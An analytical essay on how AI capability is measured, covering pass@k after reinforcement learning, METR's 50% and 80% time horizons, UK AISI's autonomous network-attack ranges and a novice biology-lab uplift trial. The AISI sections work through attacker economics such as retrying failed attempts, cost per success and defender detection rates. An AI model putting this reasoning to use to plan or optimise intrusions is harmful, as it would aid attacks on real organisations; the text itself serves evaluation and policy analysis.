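Qu then gave all three models the same reinforcement learning on mixed problems. The two Qwen models still solved nothing, but Google's Gemma-3-1B went from 0% at pass@64 to 48% at pass@1. According to the training logs, before reinforcement learning Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. Those few successes among 128,000 attempts were apparently enough for it to start improving.

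Milletarì and Kundu write that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" what a model can achieve after training, and Qu's three models illustrate both points. All three had the same pass@64 on the test problems, but only one improved, and it finished far above its earlier score. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's pass@256 as an upper limit on what training can achieve. A model can exceed that limit because training changes how it handles all problems at once, so what it learns from a success on one problem may help with another it has never solved.

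*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* similarly argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving the steps that make up a solution. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole solution in about 0.1% of attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, that figure rises to 60%. Training has only made success at each step more common, but the model will seem to have gained a new ability to anyone who looks only at the whole problem.

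In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on basic skills helped only weakly with harder tasks that also required a skill the model hadn't practised.

### What "already had the ability" can mean

According to Qu, the question of whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities is ill-posed unless one says what the model could do beforehand. Whether Gemma "already had the ability" to solve mixed problems depends on what that phrase means.

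It had some chance of solving them, but UNIFORM has some chance of solving any problem, so in this sense the phrase conveys almost no information.

Having an ability could instead mean that the base model would succeed within a certain number of attempts. A base model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts would have the ability if the limit were 5,000 attempts, but not if it were ten. As with the model that wrote correct programs 5% of the time, the extra attempts help only someone who can recognize a correct answer, which a student stuck on a contest problem usually can't do.

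Having a capability could also mean having its component skills. All three of Qu's models had those skills, but two never learned to combine them. We wouldn't ordinarily say that someone can play a sonata just because they can read music and press each key of a piano.

If having an ability requires a high success rate, as it did for the golf coach, then training often gives models new abilities, even if Yue and colleagues are right that the solutions were already among the base model's possible outputs. It would be clearer to report the success rates before and after training, the number of attempts, and whether anyone checked the reasoning. If a model fails a dangerous task 64 times in a row before reinforcement learning, its developer shouldn't assume it will still fail afterwards.

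## The length of task an AI can do at 50% and at 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a well-known measure of AI capability called the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert two hours.

The two hours are how long the task takes a human expert, not the model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

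### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes about three seconds, and the longest take up to 30 hours.

Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, though METR used estimates for some tasks without usable times. On tasks of a minute or more, the professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. A 50% success rate is therefore closer to human performance than it sounds, although the human figure covers tasks of very different lengths.

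Each model attempted each task about eight times (METR now uses six attempts). Some tasks produce a score rather than a success or failure, so they need a threshold for quality as well as one for the success rate. The researchers set a cutoff score for each of these tasks, meant to represent human performance. For the eight-hour research tasks, it was the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

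The researchers then fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones:

*p* = σ(β × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure finds *h* and β for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. (Kwa and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm, but with base 2, β is the slope per doubling of task length.)

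### Converting between success rates

Once *h* and β are known, the same curve gives a horizon for any success rate *q*:

horizon at *q* = *h* × 2^(−ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) / β)

Suppose β is 0.6. For an 80% success rate, *q* / (1 − *q*) is 4, and ln 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings, and 2^2.3 is about 5, so the 80% horizon is about one fifth of the 50% horizon. By the same calculation, the 10% horizon is about 13 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it.

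A slope of 0.6 is realistic for the models in the original study. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69.

METR reads the 50% and 80% horizons off the same fitted curve, so the 80% horizon only adds information about the curve's slope. The further a success rate is from the bulk of the data, the more its horizon depends on the assumption that the curve is logistic.

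*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different curve for success rate against task length. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, its success rate halves with each fixed increase in the task's length. The table compares the two curves for a model with a 50% horizon of two hours.

| Success rate | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Half-life curve |
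|---|---|---|
| 99% | 36 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 24 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 10% | 25 hours | 6.6 hours |
| 1% | 404 hours | 13 hours |

The two curves differ by a factor of 1.6 at 80% but by a factor of 30 at 1%, so the choice of curve matters much more to someone worried about rare successes. METR's tasks don't extend to 404 hours. Kwa and colleagues call the logistic fit "fairly good", but they also note a jump in success rates between tasks under a minute and tasks over a minute, which come from different collections.

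Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at Berkeley, drop METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI with each doubling of the time humans need. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, they fit a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, then rises roughly as METR assumes for longer tasks.

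This could make the conversions inaccurate. Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of 30-minute tasks. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a 90% horizon of about 12 minutes. But if two-minute tasks are almost as hard for the model as 30-minute ones, it may succeed at little more than 80% of them too, and its 90% horizon could be under two minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates also predict results better than the standard ones in cross-validation, which tests a statistical model on data left out when fitting it.

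### Half the tasks or half the attempts

A 50% success rate at two-hour tasks could mean that a model always succeeds at half of them and always fails at the other half, or that it has an even chance at each one. METR says it is somewhere in between. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

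So on tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 can reliably do about a third and can sometimes do about two thirds. Retrying would help only with the mixed third, unless some of the apparent failures are rare successes that METR missed. (A model with a 30% success rate on a task has a 12% chance of failing six times in a row.)

The slope of the curve depends on both how erratic the model is and how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. A 10% success rate on very long tasks might come from a few tasks that the model nearly always completes.

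### Why METR uses 50%

Kwa and colleagues use a 50% threshold partly because their method borrows from item response theory, which analyses human tests by finding the difficulty at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. They write that their set of tasks is too limited to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates, such as 95%.

METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices in the analysis.

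The time horizon is much more sensitive to the required success rate near 99% than near 50%. With a slope of 0.6 in the formula, lowering the required rate from 50% to 49% lengthens the horizon by about 5%, while lowering it from 99% to 98% more than doubles the horizon. If 2% of the tasks were broken and impossible to pass, no model could reach 99% at any task length.

Broken tasks lower a model's measured 80% horizon more than its 50% horizon. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are impossible. The model then needs to succeed at about 56% of the possible tasks to reach 50% overall, which lowers its measured 50% horizon by 23%. Reaching 80% overall requires 89% success on the possible tasks, which lowers its measured 80% horizon by 55%.

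These are good reasons to prefer 50% for measurement, but they don't show that 50% is the right success rate for deciding whether to use a model or worry about it. Jaster's account of ability would require basing the rate on what a particular employer or attacker would need, and METR didn't choose 50% that way.

### The latest horizons

METR's estimates have become less precise as models have outgrown its tasks. Even in 2025, when the best models had horizons between one and four hours, the test contained only 14 tasks in that range, as *How to game the METR plot* points out.

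METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. In early March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. That week Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra attributes the interval's width mainly to the shortage of long tasks that the model still fails.

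In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next major update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the new test includes much longer tasks, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

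If a model's 50% horizon is one 40-hour week, a slope of 0.6 would imply an 80% horizon of about eight hours. If the ratio between the two horizons were as large as in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would be under three hours.

The choice of tasks can matter more than the choice between 50% and 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates that extend METR's chart using other benchmark scores. At 80% success, the extended estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes for Google.

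This comparison uses projections, not direct METR measurements of the same models. Some of the tasks employees hand over may also be impossible, which would shorten an 80% horizon considerably. Naam considers this objection. But if a tenth of the tasks were impossible, that would explain much less than a factor of 33.

A model's horizon also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer on some of METR's own programming jobs than the staff who maintained the code. The choice between these groups could change a horizon by as much as raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% or even 90%.

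### When the percentage disappears

METR gives a success rate with its main results, but other people often leave it out when they repeat them. The title of Faisal's article doesn't include one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the length of tasks that models "could successfully complete" without giving a success rate, though it mentions that people have often misread the chart.

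A model can complete tasks much longer than its horizon and fail tasks much shorter. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes but completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the horizon as based on "the longest task that the model can complete", which is both incomplete and wrong.

Even METR has sometimes left out the success rate. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, from early 2025, first gives the model a "50% chance of success" on tasks that took experts 30 minutes, but later says only that the model performs comparably to what people can achieve in slightly over 30 minutes. At an 80% success rate, none of the models in that comparison could do tasks longer than 20 minutes, so a reader who saw only the second statement might wrongly expect the model to finish half-hour tasks as reliably as a colleague would.

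### Thresholds for attackers and for unattended work

A company that leaves a model to work alone may need a success rate far above 80%, especially if mistakes are hard to detect or reverse. The DeepSeek-V3 report acknowledges that the 50% figure might overestimate what the models can do if automating AI research requires high reliability. Kwa and colleagues also list high reliability requirements among the ways real work differs from their tasks.

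METR has responded by publishing the 80% horizon next to the 50% one and explaining why it can't yet measure 99%. These two figures are useful to a company whose staff check the model's work, but much less useful to one that wants to use the work unchecked. If a model has a 50% horizon of two hours, its 99% horizon might be 36 seconds or nearly two minutes, depending on the curve used to estimate it.

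For misuse, a 50% threshold may be too high. An attacker who can easily retry may accept one success in ten, for example from a model that completes a simulated network attack only sometimes. If attempts are independent, a 10% success rate gives a 52% chance of at least one success in seven tries. A model that seems limited to two-hour tasks at the 50% threshold might have a 10% chance of completing tasks of 7 hours on the half-life curve, or 25 hours on the logistic curve.

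METR's chart has no horizon below 50%, so it doesn't show how long a task a model can complete once in ten or once in a hundred attempts. Kwa and colleagues do give a reason not to dismiss a 50% horizon. They write that they can't rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks, "even at 50% reliability", could transform society and perhaps cause catastrophic harm.

Elsewhere, METR has given models credit for their best attempt. It ran DeepSeek-V3 several times on AI research tasks and kept the best result. It left out one task because models often did well on it by picking lucky numbers, and keeping the best of several runs would have given them an unfair advantage. A lucky result on that task is weak evidence of research ability. If the task were to guess a password, luck wouldn't matter, because any correct guess would give the attacker access.

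### Do the trends differ?

If every model's curve had the same slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would stay constant, so both would double at the same rate. The original data fit this well. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

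In that case, changing the threshold mostly changes when models reach a given task length. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings behind the 50% horizon. At the 2025 rate, models would reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about 16 months after they reached 50%. Faisal reports a faster rate from METR's November update, one doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, 80% success would come about eight months after 50%, and 99% success would come 28 months after 50%. An attacker who needs only 10% success would get it 13 months before models reached 50%.

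The doubling time seems fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

But the slope may have changed. The 50% horizon was about 11 times the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 14 times in METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with four to six times in the 2025 paper. According to METR, Opus 4.5's curve was flatter because the model did relatively well on longer tasks. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was shorter than that of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was 32 minutes.

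Two Claude models with wide error ranges are weak evidence of a new trend, and METR's later correction may have changed the ratio. But if the ratio has grown from 5 to 14, the 80% horizon has fallen another one and a half doublings behind the 50% horizon. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a company waiting for 80% success would wait about five months longer than the 2025 ratio suggests.

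## A simulated network attack completed in three attempts out of ten

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had taken over an entire simulated company network by itself. It was the first model to do so, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. That is below the 50% success rate METR uses for its main time horizon, but it may be enough for an attacker.

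AISI calls such a simulation a *cyber range*. This one, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers with built-in security weaknesses. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and an objective, and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The three successful attempts account for 96 steps, so the seven failures must have averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

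### "At least capable"

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once an attacker has access to the network. Results were still improving at the token limit, and AISI expected a larger token budget to improve them further.

AISI also noted that real networks may be harder to attack. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems.

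The conclusion doesn't include a success rate, and AISI has since used very similar wording for models with quite different rates. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi-K3, which completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) concluded that it "is capable of" attacking the same kind of system. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in eight of ten attempts, and AISI's findings, reproduced in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, also describe the model as "capable of attacking small enterprise networks with weak security".

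One success in ten attempts was therefore enough for a model to count as "capable". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a much higher threshold for its own version of the time horizon, estimating the length of cybersecurity task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

These thresholds suit different purposes. AISI uses time horizons to track trends, and any fixed threshold that AISI can measure works for that. The statement about "The Last Ones" is a warning to organizations with weak security, which need to know whether an attacker could get through at all.

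### A later version and a second network

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development, finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. An early version of GPT-5.5 had finished it in two of ten in April, according to a summary of AISI's reports in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026).

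| Model | Reported | Finished "The Last Ones" | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi-K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on the control systems of a power plant. The earlier version of Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. A month later, AISI reported that the newer version had completed the range in three of ten attempts.

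The claim that Mythos Preview can't complete Cooling Tower was therefore true of one version but false of another with the same name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) adds that Anthropic had given its partners the stronger version on 7 April. Those partners already had a model that could sometimes complete Cooling Tower when AISI published its first results, from a version that couldn't, the following week.

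Success on one range also doesn't guarantee success on the other. Claude Opus 5 did better than either version of Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" but never completed "Cooling Tower". AISI drew "no strong conclusion" from that failure about Opus 5's ability to attack industrial systems.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. For three successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the model's true rate were 65%, it would succeed three times or fewer in only about 2.5% of ten-attempt tests. If the true rate were 7%, it would succeed three times or more about as rarely.

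The newer version's six successes are not clearly different from the earlier version's three. If the two versions had the same success rate, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least as unevenly as six and three 37% of the time. Even a split at least as uneven as Opus 5's eight successes and the earlier version's three would happen 7% of the time if those two models had the same success rate.

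The "Cooling Tower" results are weak further evidence of improvement. Even if the earlier version failed all ten times, two equally good versions would produce a gap of three or more successes 21% of the time. Counting completed steps helps, since a failed attempt that reaches step 30 is better evidence of ability than one that stops at step 5.

A model that fails every attempt may still have a substantial success rate. Setting the chance of *n* failures in a row, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that *n* failures leave reasonably plausible:

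*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If all ten attempts fail, a tester can rule out only success rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. For larger numbers of attempts, this limit is close to 3/*n*, so a tester needs about 300 failures and no successes to rule out a success rate above 1%. A 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, 300 attempts would cost about $25,000 for one model on one range.

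Whether ten failures show that a model "cannot" complete an attack depends on what "cannot" means. If it means that the model will usually fail, ten failures are good evidence, since even a 26% success rate is well below half. But they don't show that an attacker with ten more attempts would fail too. At a 20% success rate, a model fails ten times in a row 11% of the time, and then has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in the next ten. One genuine success refutes the claim that a model can never complete an attack.

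Failures are also evidence about a model's ability only under the conditions of the test. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% to 30% with a larger budget. That model would have a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts on the small budget, but only a 3% chance on the large one.

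The harness, the software that runs a model as an agent, can matter as much. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness then closed the gap.

By July 2026 no model had completed "Doing Life", a 23-step range with some basic defences, but Opus 5 had reached step 22, which a completion score of zero would not show. AISI took Opus 5's progress as further evidence that models can get through a small network with basic defences when nobody responds to the attack.

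### The price of a success

If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who can start again after each failure has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The attacker also knows when an attempt has worked, because control of a network is easy to recognize. Some other harmful tasks give results that the user can't check.

Such an attacker cares about the *cost per success*, a measure that AISI credits to the security company Irregular and defines as the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. A model that succeeds 30% of the time costs 3.3 times as much per success as one that always succeeds at the same price per attempt. The extra cost is small if attempts are cheap.

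AISI's posts don't give the cost of the successful Mythos Preview attempts, so others have estimated it. Drew Breunig's early estimate was $12,500 per attempt. Crosley explains that this was too high because it priced all 100 million tokens at the output rate, which is five times the input rate. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, started from the cost of an Opus 4.6 attempt and arrived at about $880. Multiplying AISI's $85 for Opus 4.6 by five, the ratio between the two models' list prices, gives about $425.

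| Assumed cost per attempt | Cost per success at 30% | Cost per success at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| $12,500 | $41,700 | $20,800 |
| $880 | $2,900 | $1,500 |
| $425 | $1,400 | $700 |

Even if every attempt costs $425, the 7% to 65% interval for the success rate puts the cost per success between about $650 and $6,400.

Bowley argued that a human expert would do the job more cheaply and reliably, for $1,750 to $2,625. That estimate assumes 14 hours of work. At AISI's figure of 20 hours, the same hourly rates give $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as Bowley's estimate for the model. Bowley also assumed that the expert would succeed the first time, but the professionals METR timed on its own tasks succeeded in only about half of their attempts. Once the newer version of the model had completed six of ten attempts, the model looked cheaper than the expert even at $880 per attempt.

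An expert's fee may be the wrong comparison, because many would-be attackers have no expert to hire. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models a set of hacking challenges from an earlier study, whose participants had almost never solved the harder ones, even with help from 2025 chatbots. The newer models solved each challenge in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total.

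The cost per success also depends on the budget for each attempt. AISI found that it first falls as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, then rises because attempts that won't succeed run longer. An attacker could stop attempts early and start new ones, so the cheapest way to get one success may involve a lower success rate per attempt than AISI measured.

### When a failed attempt has consequences

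So far, failure has cost the attacker only money. On a real network it may alert the defenders, who can then shut the attacker out. If they do so after a fraction *d* of failed attempts, an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With a 30% success rate per attempt, the attacker's overall chance is 81% if defenders respond to one failure in ten, and 46% if they respond to half. If they respond to every failure, it is 30%, and being able to retry doesn't help. Detection does most to stop models that rarely succeed. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker with unlimited undetected attempts would almost certainly get in, but a response to just one failure in ten reduces the overall chance to 9%.

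It is hard to say what *d* is for a typical organization. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that when the US cybersecurity agency CISA staged attacks on two organizations, a water facility quickly noticed and blocked the intruders, while a government body failed to act on its alerts. AISI ran a similar test with an AI agent on a copy of its own research platform. According to Crosley, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the agent's activity, but a more advanced one recognized some of it.

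Defenders can also stop an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded, which lowers *p* itself. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), AI attackers had success rates of 41% to 100% on networks that didn't respond to the attacks. When AI agents defended the networks, the rates fell to between 0% and 55%.

Shutting out an attacker may stop a spy who wants a particular company's secrets, but a criminal who will take any victim can move on to another company. If 100 companies had networks like "The Last Ones", a model with a 30% success rate would take over about 30 of them with one attempt at each.

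Real networks differ from one another, though, so attempts may not be independent, and retrying achieves nothing against a network the model can never get through. Dependence can also help the attacker, because an earlier attempt can improve a later one's chance of success. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by using the progress a different model had made earlier on the same target.

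All these calculations start after the attacker has got into the network. If getting in worked one time in ten, a 30% success rate on the rest would mean 3% overall.

### Was Mythos Preview a leap?

In June 2026 Epoch AI collected the public evidence on whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. It combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index, which mostly measures how well models turn known software flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

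Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks and that its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI attributed part of this disagreement to the two versions of Mythos Preview, since GPT-5.5 performed similarly to the earlier one. Some of the benchmarks were also too easy to distinguish the two models.

The sceptics have a stronger case on finding new flaws. Disclosures of serious flaws by 21 organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was a clear advance in exploiting flaws, but its advantage in finding them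 on a fixed budget was uncertain.

The index also mixes different success thresholds. It uses the average single-attempt success rate for AISI's hacking challenges, while OpenAI counts one of its own cyber ranges as passed if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would pass such a range 56% of the time.

### A network with no planted route

AISI had built a way through "The Last Ones" for models to find, so success there may show little about a network whose owners had tried to secure it. In December 2026 AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a harder range with stronger security and no deliberate route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

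GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve successes out of twelve make a true success rate below about 78% implausible, by the same calculation that gives an upper limit of 26% after ten failures. Someone who requires 80%, like the golf coach, might want a few more runs, but almost anyone else would agree that GPT-6.2 Astra can complete this attack. The median cost of a success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, and there were no failed runs to add to the cost.

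The remaining doubts concern the background conditions. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results apply to the models without the protections they have in public products. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits from AISI's technical report. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. It was small and, unlike most company networks, used no cloud services. A setup mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

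Changes such as a larger budget or a person guiding the model would make the attack easier. AISI tested the models working alone and didn't measure how much they could help a human attacker.

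## Novices using AI in a biology laboratory

AISI's network tests measured what models can do alone. In a biology laboratory, somebody has to do the work by hand, so much of the concern over AI and biological weapons is about what a person could do with a model's help. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

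### What the trial found

Most participants were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, which used low-risk materials, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

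Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked, so "success" means succeeding at least once in eight weeks, which is closer to pass@k than to pass@1. The figures for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the team that ran the trial.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
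| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, and the AI group succeeded at that task about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in molecular cloning.

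Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial gives little information about the size of the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could be anything from 1.6% to 17%. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

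The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect, but poor evidence that AI had no effect.

Outside experts had also expected more. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 47 specialists in biosecurity and virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it.

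### The model's ability and the user's

Risk assessments often merge the claim that a model can do something with the claim that a person using the model can do it. Harding and Sharadin separate the two claims in a footnote. Their example is that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that can't create malware itself. They leave claims about users to another paper.

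*Smart Moral Technologies and Anti-Intellectualism about Abilities* discusses the philosophical view that people know how to do something because they have the ability to do it intentionally. If that ability can depend on a device, a novice who succeeds only with a chatbot's help might still know how to do the task, but this doesn't settle how often the novice has to succeed.

Only one of the two claims holds in this trial, and it is the one that failed in the malware example. OpenAI's o3 had done better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the AI group could use o3, but nearly all of them failed to complete the core tasks. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes for METR that trials like this measure a model's maximum capability combined with people's ability to use it.

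A novice's badly worded question can hide what a model is able to do. A tester making a claim about the model should try to remove that obstacle, but if the claim is about novices using the model, the bad wording is part of what the tester wants to measure. The novices certainly didn't draw out everything the models could do. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret pictures. But practice alone may not fix this, since people who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

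Studies of this kind usually report *uplift*, the change in what people can do when they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids using "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

Uplift compares two success rates, so it can be zero whether both are high or both are low. Five people completed the core tasks without AI, so novices can sometimes do them with or without a model. If one success is enough to count, "a novice using the model can do it" is true, but it doesn't show how much the model helped. Neither group reached the golf coach's threshold of 80%, so the claim is false for both by that standard.

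### Ten answers and no way to choose

A model with a 30% success rate on a laboratory question is very likely to give at least one correct answer in ten independent attempts. An expert who can recognize a correct answer benefits from the extra attempts, but a novice who picks one at random still has only a 30% chance of being right. The novice could instead choose the most common answer, which helps if the wrong answers all differ, but not if the model keeps making the same mistake.

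Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or to ask a useful follow-up question. Participants' opinions of the models fit this explanation. Between weeks two and eight, people in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

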